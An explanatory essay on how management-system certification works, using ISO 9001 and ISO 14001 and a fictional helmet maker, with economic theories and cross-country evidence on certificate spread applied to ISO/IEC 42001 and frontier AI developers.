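# Management-system certification from ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001 for AI

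## How management-system standards and certificates work

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must set policy, assess risk, assign duties, check its own work and improve, but not what results it must achieve. The best known are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes both. An organisation that follows one of these standards can hire an outside auditing firm, called a certification body, to issue a certificate confirming that it does. In December 2023, ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a standard of the same kind for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 42001. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews it requires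 make up an AI management system.

### Products and processes

A product standard covers the thing sold. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, specifies how hard a blow the helmet must absorb, and a laboratory can test this by dropping a helmet onto an anvil and measuring the shock inside. A process standard covers how a firm makes the helmet or runs its business. Under ISO 9001, which is a process standard, the helmet maker must establish what its customers and the law require, decide how to check that its helmets comply, keep records of the checks, and find the cause when a batch fails, but the standard doesn't specify how hard a blow the helmet must absorb.

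ISO's binding rules for its drafting committees bar management-system standards from containing product specifications, test methods or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for whatever the organisation sells (ISO, 2021). The same rules call for standards that suit organisations of every size, in all relevant sectors and cultures, which a fixed limit would make difficult. Two firms can therefore hold the same certificate and perform very differently. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate has set environmental objectives and tracks its progress towards them, but its emissions may still be higher than an uncertified neighbour's.

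### The common cycle and the common clauses

All these standards are based on a routine called plan-do-check-act, which the American statistician W. Edwards Deming made popular among manufacturers. An organisation decides what it wants to achieve and what could go wrong (plan), carries out the work as planned (do), measures what happened (check), and corrects what fell short (act). Repeating this cycle is supposed to produce improvement, so the standards require evidence that the organisation has carried it out.

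ISO also obliges its committees to write the standards to one pattern, the harmonized structure. Every management-system standard that sets requirements has the same clause numbers in the same order, with the same titles, core definitions and basic text. Committees add the matter of their own subject, and while they draft they keep the shared text in blue and their additions in black. A committee that wants to depart from the shared text must justify the deviation in a report. The first three clauses are preliminary (purpose, references, definitions). DQS's *Definition of High Level Structure*, from a German certification body, identifies clauses 4 to 10 as the ones that matter for certification. For a helmet maker under ISO 9001 they come to roughly this:

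| Clause | Place in the cycle | What the helmet maker does |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Sets the frame | Works out who depends on its helmets and draws the boundary of the system |
| 5. Leadership | Throughout | Has its directors sign a quality policy and name who is responsible for what |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Lists what could go wrong and sets objectives, such as fewer returned helmets |
| 7. Support | Do | Provides trained staff, working equipment and controlled documents |
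| 8. Operation | Do | Designs, buys, moulds and tests according to its own procedures |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Measures results, audits itself and puts the findings before its directors |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Traces failures to their cause and changes the procedure |

ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, follows the same pattern. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does too. Its additions include an assessment of how an AI system may affect people and society, and an annex of AI-specific controls. The shared pattern makes a second certificate cheaper than the first. A software company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its existing document control, internal audits and management reviews to AI. In its drafting rules, ISO also asks committees to make combined audits easy. LRQA, a British certification body, advertises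 this saving to its clients. It has an interest in selling them more certificates, but the reasoning is sound. The saving also affects how fast a new standard can spread among firms already certified to an older one.

ISO 9001 first appeared in 1987, alongside ISO 9002 and ISO 9003, according to DQS. ISO 14001 followed in 1996, ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. ISO revises the standards from time to time, and the two oldest have new editions this year. The new ISO 14001 came out on 15 April 2026, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. DNV, a Norwegian certification body, describes it as mainly a clarification, with few new requirements. ISO launched the new ISO 9001 on 16 September (ISO, 2026). Global ACI, the international association for the bodies that oversee certifiers, gives certified firms three years to move to it. Nearly all the research on what ISO 9001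 and ISO 14001 achieved therefore concerns earlier editions.

### One firm's path to a certificate

Marlow Helmets, an invented firm, designs and makes adult helmets at one site and sells imported children's helmets from a warehouse at another. A supermarket chain has told Marlow that it prefers suppliers with ISO 9001 certification. The chain could send its own inspectors, which is called a second-party audit (if Marlow inspected itself, that would be a first-party audit). It would rather rely on a third party, a certification body with no stake in the sale.

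ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015) sets out ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies. IAS, an American organization that oversees certifiers, summarizes the certification procedure step by step in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

Marlow begins by choosing the scope, which is the set of products, sites and activities that the certificate will list as covered. It applies for "design and manufacture of adult bicycle helmets" at the factory and leaves out the import business. The client proposes the scope, but the certification body discusses the boundary with Marlow and must conclude in its audit report whether the scope is appropriate. If it is certified, Marlow will be able to call itself an ISO 9001 company, and only a buyer who reads the scope on the certificate will learn that it doesn't cover the children's helmets.

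Next Marlow documents its system by writing a policy, objectives, procedures for design and testing, and forms for recording the results. It may hire a consultant for this, but not the certification body, which would then be auditing its own work. Marlow also has to run the system for a while, because the auditors will want to see that it has audited itself and that its directors have reviewed the findings.

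The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, confirm the scope and judge whether Marlow is ready for stage 2. If they notice that nobody has scheduled a management review, they report this as an area of concern, and Marlow has time to fix it before it counts against the firm. In stage 2 the auditors visit the factory on agreed dates to find out whether people do what the documents describe and whether the system is effective. They interview staff, watch the work and check a sample of records.

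Any failure by Marlow to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes nonconformities as minor or major by their effect on the management system. Two unsigned test sheets in an otherwise orderly file would be minor, since the system can still achieve its intended results. An impact rig that nobody has calibrated for two years would be major, because it raises significant doubt about whether the helmets meet their specification. Several minor nonconformities against one requirement can also add up to a major one. For each finding, the auditors must cite the requirement and the evidence, but they must not suggest the cause or the remedy, which Marlow has to work out for itself.

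The certification body cannot certify Marlow until Marlow has corrected the major nonconformity and the body has verified the correction. For the unsigned sheets, Marlow needs only an acceptable plan to correct the problem. If the body cannot verify the major correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. People at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify Marlow.

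The certification cycle normally lasts three years from that decision. Auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certification body applies less scrutiny after a surveillance audit than it did for the initial decision. As IAS summarises the rule, the body can maintain the certificate based on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, without a further independent review, unless a major problem has come up.

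The supermarket now has an independent opinion that Marlow's system conforms to ISO 9001 within the stated scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that audits rely on sampling, so they cannot guarantee full conformity, and that the certified firm remains responsible for results. The audit does not check legal compliance, although the auditors do look at whether the system enables the firm to meet its legal duties. Certification bodies must also protect their clients' confidential information. Outsiders can find out whether a certificate is valid, but they do not ordinarily see the audit report.

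### Payment and accreditation

Marlow pays the certification body for the audits, and the supermarket relies on the result without paying. ISO earns money by selling copies of its standards, but it issues no certificates and does not allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification, so a firm is wrong to call itself "certified by ISO". Most certification bodies are private companies competing for clients, though governments can run them too.

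Clients pay for their own certification, so an auditor who displeases a client may lose the client. ISO acknowledges this problem in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which describes the client's payment as "a potential threat to impartiality". The standard requires a certification body to base its decisions on objective evidence, document its conflicts of interest and how it deals with them, and refuse the work where a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, as when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent for a certificate. The client still pays under these rules, so impartiality depends heavily on whether anyone enforces them.

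That task falls to accreditation bodies. Accreditation is an independent authority's formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. In Britain the authority is UKAS, and in the United States the best known is ANAB, which belongs to ANSI. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* describes a chain in which ANAB assesses the certification body and the certification body audits the firm. Firms pay fees to their certification body, which pays fees to its accreditor. Accreditation bodies also assess one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to ANAB's *International Recognition*. They do so under an agreement that Global ACI now manages in place of two older associations. UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Much of a certificate's value to an exporter is that a buyer abroad can accept it without sending an inspector.

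Accreditation is voluntary for certification bodies, and ISO advises that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two certificates to the same standard can therefore carry quite different assurance, because an accreditor may have examined only one of the bodies that issued them. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, an international database. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, appeared only in July 2025.

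### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Most organisations that might want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate use AI or build ordinary products with it. A few are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies have warned that their most capable models could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems.

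Their main written response is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out the dangerous levels of capability a developer tests new models for and commits it to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. The safeguards may include restrictions on who can use the model or tighter protection of its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Some frameworks also set conditions for halting development. Measures like these, aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable models, are frontier-risk practices.

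A frontier safety framework sets capability limits for particular dangers. ISO's drafting rules keep such limits out of ISO/IEC 42001, and Dhiman observes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law. An AI management system could therefore, in principle, cover a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, or only matters such as data quality, bias and customer complaints, depending largely on the scope the developer chooses and the risks it lists.

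ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread among an earlier generation of firms partly because foreign buyers asked for them. One question for AI is whether ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading among developers in the same way. Another is whether a frontier developer's certificate, if it has one, covers its frontier-risk practices or only its general AI governance.

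## Why firms seek certificates and buyers ask for them

Most firms with an ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 certificate had no legal duty to get one, and many paid heavily for it. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) put the average cost of a quality certificate in 1996 at about $187,000, ranging from $50,000 to several million dollars. The earlier studies they reviewed had mixed results on whether certification improved a firm's operations or sales. Researchers have therefore looked for the benefits of a certificate in a firm's dealings with outsiders. Their theories differ in their predictions about which firms will certify first and whether those firms will be better than the rest.

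### Certificates as signals

A supermarket can drop-test a few of Marlow's helmets, but it cannot watch the factory all year. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this kind of ignorance can damage a market. Buyers who cannot tell sound cars from bad ones will not pay extra for sound ones, so the owners of sound cars stop selling.

Three years later Michael Spence, another economist, described a way out. A college degree can show employers who the productive workers are, even if college teaches nothing, as long as less productive workers find the degree too costly to be worth getting. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, apply his reasoning to ISO 14001. Let B be the extra profit a certificate brings from buyers who value it, and c the cost of getting and keeping it. The certificate separates good firms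 from poor ones only if

c_good < B < c_poor

Suppose Marlow already runs an orderly factory and can certify for $80,000. A careless rival would have to spend $300,000 rebuilding its procedures. If the certificate is worth $200,000 to either firm, Marlow gains $120,000 by certifying and the rival would lose $100,000. Only Marlow certifies, so the supermarket can infer that Marlow is the better firm, even if the audit changed nothing in the factory.

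Suppose consultants start selling ready-made manuals and audit coaching, which cut the rival's cost to $150,000. The rival now gains $50,000 by certifying, so both firms do it and the supermarket can no longer tell them apart. Once buyers notice, they have no reason to pay extra, and Marlow's benefit shrinks too. Certification now separates the two firms only if the benefit lies between $80,000 and $150,000, whereas the upper limit was $300,000 before the consultants arrived.

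The more a standard helps weak firms, the less its certificate reveals about which firms are strong. If better procedures would save the rival $120,000 in scrapped helmets, its net cost falls from $300,000 to $180,000. That is again below the benefit, so the rival would certify too. Marlow saves little because its procedures are already good. King and colleagues call this effect a paradox in the design of such standards. Their own data on American factories go against the signalling account, since the factories that certified to ISO 14001 tended to pollute more than others in their industry.

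However, the certified factories were more likely to have a working environmental management system, which may be what some buyers want to know. After choosing a good supplier, a buyer still has to make sure that it keeps its promises. Ford, for example, could not see whether the tyre maker Bridgestone-Firestone was maintaining its process controls. When quality management broke down during a strike at one plant, the faulty tyres caused severe losses for both companies. Evidence that a system is running is useful to a buyer with this worry, even if the supplier's quality is only average.

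On this view, firms are most likely to certify when their buyers are far away, foreign or in long relationships with them. King and colleagues found all three patterns, although the evidence on foreign buyers was weaker. Suppliers to car makers were also much more likely to certify, though no more likely to have had a working system beforehand. This fits the idea that powerful buyers reward the certificate because they cannot observe a supplier's system.

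### Certificates as club membership

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compare ISO 14001 to a club. Marlow could run an environmental management system without a certificate, but few buyers would know about it or believe Marlow's account of it. Certification lets Marlow use a name that buyers already recognise. The name is a club good, meaning that firms outside the club cannot use it and one member's use does not leave less of it for the others. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash argue that this shared reputation leads firms to take on costs they would not bear alone. They cite estimates of $25,000 to over $100,000 per site for setting up a system and having an outsider audit it.

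In Spence's model, a certificate fails if careless firms can get it, but in club theory, a club can admit such firms and still do good if membership makes them improve. Even firms with poor records of obeying environmental law can join ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash found that American sites complied better as members than they would have without joining.

Members may also be tempted to enjoy the club's reputation without doing the work. Suppose that running the system properly costs a member $60,000 a year and the reputation is worth $100,000 a year to it. A member that lets the system lapse saves $60,000 and risks losing $100,000, so it comes out ahead on average if the chance of discovery is below 60%. If a certified factory that has let its system lapse poisons a river, buyers think less of every certificate. Honest members then get a smaller return on their $60,000, and some may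 start to shirk as well.

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) lists three defences against shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. ISO certification depends mainly on the audits, because the reports are confidential and the main sanction, loss of the certificate, falls on the auditor's own paying client. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) mentions anecdotal evidence that auditors do not usually fail the firms that hire them. If so, the chance of being caught could easily be too low to deter shirking.

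Stricter rules would protect the name but put firms off joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this as a tension in all clubs and examine how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled it in its own voluntary programmes. A large membership makes a name familiar to buyers, up to a point, but if every firm belongs, the name no longer helps buyers tell firms apart. ISO tended to favour a large membership over stricter rules.

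### Coercion, professional norms and imitation

Institutional theory in sociology starts from the observation that organisations in the same field become similar, often for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Guler and colleagues apply the theory's three mechanisms to ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001.

Coercive pressure comes from organisations that control something a firm needs. European Union directives required registered quality systems for some products. In the United States, the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and other agencies decided in the mid-1990s to accept ISO certification from their suppliers. Private customers could exert just as much pressure. In a 1991 survey of large firms in five European countries, more than half required certified supplies. Certificates should therefore be most common where governments and multinational companies buy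 a large share of what firms sell.

Normative pressure works through people who share the same training. Engineers and production managers brought ISO 9000 into manufacturing because it matched what they had learned about running a factory properly. Countries with more of this expertise should have more certificates, even if customers don't ask for them.

Firms also imitate one another, which is known in the theory as mimetic pressure. A firm unsure whether certification is worthwhile may copy a rival that has it, either to learn from the rival or for fear of losing business to it. Guler and colleagues extend this idea to countries. If Thai and Brazilian firms export the same goods, a rise in Thai certificates should lead Brazilian firms to seek certification, even when the two countries sell to different customers.

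Some scholars think firms also seek certification to head off regulation. An industry that can point to a voluntary scheme may persuade legislators that it needs no new law. Firms with this motive would be expected to certify when legislation threatens and lose interest when the threat passes. Potoski and Prakash accept that this happens, but reply that a scheme founded for this reason can become more serious later, so its effects matter more than its founders' motives.

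These pressures often occur together and are hard to separate in practice. A supplier that gets certified after its main customer does may be meeting the customer's demand, acting on a professional outlook the two share, or copying the customer.

### Contagion along supply chains

The effect of demanding customers comes down to simple arithmetic. Let s be the share of a firm's sales that goes to buyers who insist on a certificate, R its total sales, m its profit margin on those sales and c the cost of certification. The firm gains by certifying when

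s × R × m > c

Marlow sells $20 million of helmets a year at a 10% margin. A supermarket chain that accounts for 5% of those sales announces that it will drop uncertified suppliers. Marlow could lose $1 million in sales and $100,000 in profit. The certificate costs $80,000, so Marlow certifies, although the buyers who account for the other 95% of its sales never asked it to.

Marlow's break-even share is 4%. A competitor with half the sales and the same costs would wait to certify until buyers who insist on a certificate made up 8% of its business, so large firms should certify earlier than small ones. These figures compare one year's profit with the whole cost. If the $80,000 covers a full three-year cycle and the supermarket would not buy from Marlow during that time without a certificate, Marlow's break-even share falls to about 1.3%. If Marlow could easily sell the same helmets to someone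 else, it would lose less by refusing to certify, and the share would be higher.

Certification spreads further when certified firms make the same demand of their own suppliers. Marlow must control the quality of the foam and straps it buys, and asking for a supplier's certificate is cheaper than visiting its factory. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, explains the standard's global spread this way. European firms certified first and required certificates of their suppliers, including those abroad. The standard then spread within the suppliers' countries to firms that did not export to Europe. For ISO 14001, Berliner and Prakash cite Japanese data in which certified sites were 50% more likely than others to require particular environmental practices of their suppliers.

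The inequality has no term for how well a firm is run, so a careless firm will also get certified if enough of its customers insist on it. Firms will keep their certificates even when every firm has one. Buyers can then no longer use the certificate to tell firms apart, but a firm that gave it up would still lose the customers who require it.

### Exporting strict standards

If foreign buyers can make a firm certify, trade might raise standards in countries whose own laws are weak. David Vogel, a political scientist, called a related process the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car emissions led other states to tighten theirs. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that firms exporting to a large, rich and strict market have to meet its rules and, having paid to do so, would like their own country to adopt them too. They could then make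 one version of the product for everyone and gain an edge over local competitors that had not yet adapted. In the opposite process, the Delaware effect, governments compete for business by relaxing their rules, as American states did with company law.

Vogel's original argument dealt mainly with rules about traded products, and rules about production processes spread less easily between countries. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from the car whether the factory dumped its solvents in a river. Making two versions of a car is expensive, so the manufacturer has a reason to build every car to the stricter rule. A manufacturer with two factories saves much less by running both to the stricter rule. Trade law is another obstacle, and Berliner and Prakash report environmentalists' complaint that the World Trade Organization prevents governments from imposing process standards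 on imports.

Private buyers do not face that restriction, so Ford can refuse parts from an uncertified factory even where the American government could not ban them. In *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes* (2004), Potoski and Prakash therefore expect a California effect for ISO 14001, with more certificates in countries whose main trading partners have many. Berliner and Prakash found that export pressure led to certification only in countries known for corrupt or weak enforcement. They argue that exporters there have the most to gain from a foreign certificate, because buyers otherwise assume that they pollute like their neighbours.

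ISO 14001, however, does not spread limits on emissions as California's car rules did, because it contains none. Potoski and Prakash note that a firm does not even have to show that its environmental performance has improved.

### Whether buyers care about harm to others

The buyers discussed so far ask for certificates to protect themselves. A supermarket wants its helmet supplier certified to ISO 9001 because defective helmets lead to returns and lawsuits. If buyers pay only to reduce their own risks, the history of ISO 9001 gives no reason to expect demand for a certificate that benefits strangers. Even a buyer who cares about strangers may leave the expense to other buyers. Potoski and Prakash observe that consumers who say they prefer green products often do not act on that preference. Green products have sold best when they also benefited the buyer directly, as an efficient refrigerator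 does by lowering electricity bills.

ISO 14001 is a partial counterexample because buyers pushed for certification even though pollution from a parts factory falls mostly on the people who live near it. Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to certify, and Berliner and Prakash report that Airbus and Boeing pressed their suppliers to do the same.

Buyers were still mainly concerned with how a supplier's environmental harm could affect them, rather than with the harm to others. An environmental accident can close a factory and leave its customers short of parts, and King and colleagues add that a supplier's pollution can damage a buyer's reputation. Berliner and Prakash describe campaigners, consumers and investors who turn against companies with polluting suppliers.

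That part can be small, because it depends on whether outsiders notice the harm, trace it to a particular supplier and blame the supplier's customers. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outsiders may punish a firm for lacking a certificate without rewarding it for having one. A buyer who mainly fears blame has reason to ask for a certificate that critics recognise, but much less reason to read its scope or pay for a stricter one.

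Catastrophic risk from AI fits this pattern less well than pollution does. A bank that licenses a model for customer service suffers if the model leaks account details. If a stranger uses the same model to help make a biological weapon, few people will blame the bank. The bank might lose the service if a government shut the model down, so it has some interest in preventing the disaster, but its loss would be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else.

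### What the theories predict for an AI certificate

The theories lead to different expectations for ISO/IEC 42001.

| Theory | Who should certify first | What should happen as certificates spread |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Well-run developers whose buyers cannot inspect them | The certificate loses value if careless developers can get it cheaply |
| Club | Firms without a strong name of their own | A scandal at one certified firm hurts all of them, and weak audits attract shirkers |
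| Coercion | Suppliers to governments and large companies | Numbers jump when a major buyer or regulator changes its rules |
| Professional norms | Firms whose compliance staff already run ISO/IEC 27001 | Certificates follow the profession, with or without customer demand |
| Imitation | Close rivals of certified firms | Certificates cluster among firms that sell the same thing |
| Contagion | Large firms that sell to other businesses, then their suppliers | Growth continues after the certificate has stopped distinguishing anyone |
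| California effect | Exporters to strict markets, above all from countries that buyers distrust | Management systems spread further than limits on risk |

The two inequalities give sharper results for frontier developers. A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual sales, a 10% margin and a certification cost of $1 million should certify as soon as buyers representing 0.1% of its sales insist on it. If certification spreads by contagion, a threshold this low implies that nearly every frontier developer with business customers will get a certificate.

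The certificate would be a poor signal for the same reason. Suppose it is worth $50 million to any such developer, and costs a careful one $1 million and a careless one $5 million. Both would certify. The standard would separate them only if it required something that cost a careless developer more than $50 million, such as holding back a profitable model until it has passed its safety tests.

The same comparison of cost and sales applies to what a certificate covers. Extending it to frontier-risk practices adds cost, and the developer gains only the sales that depend on the extension. If business customers ask about data leaks and wrong answers but never about frontier risks such as biological weapons, the extension brings in no sales, and buyer pressure gives the developer no reason to include those practices.

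## Cross-country studies of the spread of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

In September 1993, six years after the ISO 9000 family appeared, Britain held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 certificates, or 60%. By December 1998 the world total had reached 271,847 and Britain's share had fallen to 22%. China had gone from 35 certificates to 8,245, Brazil from 113 to 3,712 and Kenya from none to 416. Guler and colleagues took these counts from an annual survey that the Mobil oil company started and ISO continued. If foreign buyers spread the standard, countries that sold to heavily certified markets should have gained certificates faster than others. Several research groups have tested this prediction on samples of up to 130 countries.

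Most cross-country studies record how many certificates each country has in each year, then estimate how closely that number moves with exports, foreign investment, income, regulation and other factors. Most countries have few certificates and a handful have thousands, so most researchers use a negative binomial model, a regression for counts that vary far more than an ordinary count model allows. Many also add country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself in other years, so that a lasting national trait, such as Germany's engineering tradition, cannot account for the result.

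### Measuring certification in export markets

To test for pressure from foreign buyers, a researcher needs a single figure for how much certification a country's exporters meet in the places they sell to. The simplest version appears in Berliner and Prakash's *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*. For each export market, they multiply the number of certificates there by the share of the country's exports that goes there, and then add up the results:

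trade-weighted certification = Σ (certificates in market j × share of exports going to market j)

Suppose countries A and B each export $10 billion of goods a year, all to Japan and the United States. Country A sends 80% of its exports to Japan, while country B sends 80% to the United States. At the end of 2000, Japan had 5,556 ISO 14001 certificates and the United States had 1,042.

A: 0.8 × 5,556 + 0.2 × 1,042 = 4,653

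B: 0.2 × 5,556 + 0.8 × 1,042 = 1,945

If their economies are the same size, A and B are equally open to trade, but A's figure is more than twice B's. If B doubled its exports and kept the same split between its two markets, its figure would stay at 1,945. The figure would rise only if B sent a larger share of its exports to Japan or if more firms in its two markets got certified.

Guler and colleagues, who devised an earlier version for ISO 9000, counted both imports and exports. They squared each share before multiplying because they expected a dominant partner to have a disproportionate influence. In their 2004 study, Potoski and Prakash also squared the shares but counted only exports. Squaring widens the gap in the example, to 3,598 for A and 889 for B. It also lowers the scores of countries that export to many markets. A country that divides its exports equally between two markets with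 5,000 certificates each would score 2,500 instead of 5,000, even though it sells only to heavily certified places. Guler and colleagues' results were similar without the squaring.

A more serious weakness is that these measures use the total number of certificates in a market, which depends partly on the market's size. Denmark had 580 ISO 14001 certificates in 2000, more than half the American total, though its economy was a small fraction of the size. A Danish customer was therefore much more likely than an American one to know the standard, yet exports to the United States raise a country's score more. Berliner and Prakash checked for this with a second model that measured certificates relative to GDP, and their main result for exports held.

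### ISO 9000 and its foreign customers

Guler and colleagues applied their measure to 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, for a total of 468 country-year observations. These countries held 98% of the world's certificates. In their model, a country whose trade-weighted certification was 10% higher had about 7% more certificates the following year (coefficient 0.722, standard error 0.067). The same percentage increase in foreign-owned investment relative to GDP went with 3.6% more certificates (coefficient 0.369), and in government consumption relative to GDP with 4.5% more (coefficient 0.463).

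They also tested whether countries copied their competitors. For each pair of countries, they compared the mix of exports and imports across 34 industries and gave more weight to certificates in countries with a similar mix. This effect was much smaller, with a 10% increase in the weighted certificates linked to 1.4% more certificates in the country itself (0.146). They used the number of technical articles a country's residents published as a proxy for professional expertise, and it made no clear difference.

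Some of these findings depended on the choice of model. In an ordinary regression on the logarithm of the counts, government consumption and competition were no longer statistically significant, but trade and foreign investment still were. Technical articles became significant in two other versions. The evidence for pressure from trading partners and foreign-owned companies is therefore stronger than the evidence for pressure from governments or rivals.

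Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, extended the sample to 130 countries and the years 1995 to 2001. They worried that Guler and colleagues had excluded too many poor countries because of missing data. They measured certificates per million inhabitants and included each country's certificates from the previous year as an explanatory variable, since existing certification tends to lead to more.

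Their simpler trade variable was exports to the European Union and Japan as a share of GDP. An increase of six percentage points (one standard deviation) was associated with about 8% more certificates per head in the same year. Because part of each year's gain carries over into the next, a lasting increase of that size would eventually raise certificates per head by about 31%. The estimate was somewhat larger without the rich countries. Unlike the trade-weighted measure, this variable does not separate redirecting exports towards Europe from exporting more to everyone, since either raises a country's score.

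Neumayer and Perkins found no effect of government involvement in the economy, which casts further doubt on the earlier result for government consumption. Foreign investment had a weak effect in the full sample and no significant effect among developing countries. Certificates were more common where manufacturing made up more of the economy, more children attended secondary school and firms faced a lighter regulatory burden. They were also more common where workers were less productive. Neumayer and Perkins take this as a sign that firms considered what certification would cost and save them, as well as what customers and rivals were doing, but they warn against inferring causes from such correlations.

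National totals do not show which firms got certified. If Brazil's exports to Germany and its certificates both rise, the new certificates may belong to firms that sell nothing to Germany. Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* addresses this with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. Corbett divided the claim that supply chains spread the standard into four necessary conditions and tested each on the firms' answers. The results were consistent with the standard having spread partly from European buyers to their suppliers abroad, and then to firms that did not export to Europe. An earlier survey cited by Guler and colleagues is also consistent with this account, since American and Canadian firms that exported to heavily certified regions such as Europe tended to have more certificates than other firms in the two countries.

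Exporters are a minority of firms in most countries, but if other firms follow them and also seek certification, a modest amount of trade with markets where certification is common can lead to a large number of certificates.

### The conditional effect of trade on ISO 14001

In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) used data on ISO 14001 from 108 countries over seven years to look for a California effect, in which trade raises standards. They found that trade encouraged certification if a country's major export markets had adopted the standard. In the example above, this pressure would be much stronger in country A than in country B, although both export the same amount.

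A government therefore could not expect more certificates merely from opening its economy. If most of the new exports went to buyers who had never heard of ISO 14001, exporters would have no reason to pay for certification. Total openness may still matter. Berliner and Prakash, who studied 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, found more certificates in countries that exported a larger share of their GDP, even after allowing for where the exports went. One possible reason is that exporters everywhere sell to buyers who don't know them and want some assurance.

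The effect of export markets is statistically clear but fairly small. In Potoski and Prakash's 2004 study of 59 countries, an increase in trade-weighted certification from one standard deviation below the average to one above was associated with 28.5 more certified sites, with other variables held at their averages. The study used a single year of data, so it could not test whether a country's certificates rose after its customers' did.

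Berliner and Prakash followed countries over time and let the effect vary with corruption, which they used as a sign of weak environmental enforcement. They measured corruption on a World Bank scale from about −2.5 (most corrupt) to 2.5 (least), with an average of zero. At −1, roughly the level of Nigeria or Paraguay in 2009, the same two-standard-deviation move brought only 3.27 more certificates. That is a noticeable gain for a typical country in the sample, where the median was 18, but small next to the 55,316 certificates China had in 2007. Pressure from export markets may help explain how ISO 14001 gained a foothold in many poorer countries, but it explains much less of the world total.

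The study concludes that export markets matter only where governance is poor, but its estimates suggest that they matter more widely. The effect stayed positive and significant up to a governance score of about 1, the level of Slovenia, Botswana and Uruguay, and most countries score lower. More precisely, the effect weakens as enforcement improves and disappears in the best-governed countries. These countries had more certificates to begin with, which suggests that their firms had other reasons to certify. Their higher numbers also count against the suspicion that firms in corrupt countries certify because certificates are cheaper there.

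Foreign investment may work in a similar way. Prakash and Potoski argued in 2007 that the investor's home country matters more than the total amount invested. If so, a Thai factory with a Japanese owner is more likely to get certified than one whose owner comes from a country with few certificates. Berliner and Prakash tested this by weighting the certificates in each investor's home country by that country's share of the foreign investment. They found no significant effect on average. The gain was 1.69 certificates at a corruption score of −1, but it disappeared at a score of about zero, the level of Brazil and Turkey. The effect also lost significance in the GDP-based model once they included exports, so the evidence for investment is weaker than for trade.

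### Home institutions in the first years

Guler and colleagues had no yearly data from before 1992, when ISO 9000 was already five years old and well established in Europe. They acknowledge that the forces they found may not have operated at the start. Counts for ISO 14001 exist from the beginning, and *In Search of ISO* (Delmas, 2003) used them to study 102 countries from 1996 to 2000.

Delmas expected trade to matter less in this period. Companies in a country that exports heavily may still face no pressure to certify if hardly anyone abroad has a certificate yet. Someone also has to train auditors, advise firms and persuade regulators before the first local company can certify at reasonable cost. She therefore looked at conditions in each country, including how strict its environmental policy was and how hard it would be for a government to reverse that policy.

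When she tested trade without these conditions, a tenfold increase in trade-weighted certification was associated with about 65% more certificates. When she added them, in a fixed-effects model of the 67 countries whose counts changed over the period, the estimate fell to 20% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The presence of foreign multinationals and competition from similar exporters also made no significant difference. Credible government commitment did make a significant difference, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about a quarter more certificates. A tenfold increase in ISO 9000 certificates, relative to the size of the economy, was associated with roughly twice as many ISO 14001 certificates.

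By comparison, Guler and colleagues' estimate for ISO 9000 implies that a tenfold increase in their trade measure would multiply certificates by about five. The contrast fits the idea that home institutions start the spread of certification and trade drives it later. However, the two studies cover different standards as well as different phases, and they use different trade measures and statistical models. No study in this group followed one standard from its first certificates to maturity and estimated the early and late effects separately.

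Delmas may also have understated the role of trade. If European customers first made a supplier adopt ISO 9000, and this later made ISO 14001 cheap to add, then trade contributed to both certifications. Controlling for ISO 9000 removes this indirect effect from the estimate for trade. Delmas herself suggests that trade probably worked through ISO 9000. When she left ISO 9000 out of the model, the estimate for trade more than doubled, though it was still just short of statistically significant.

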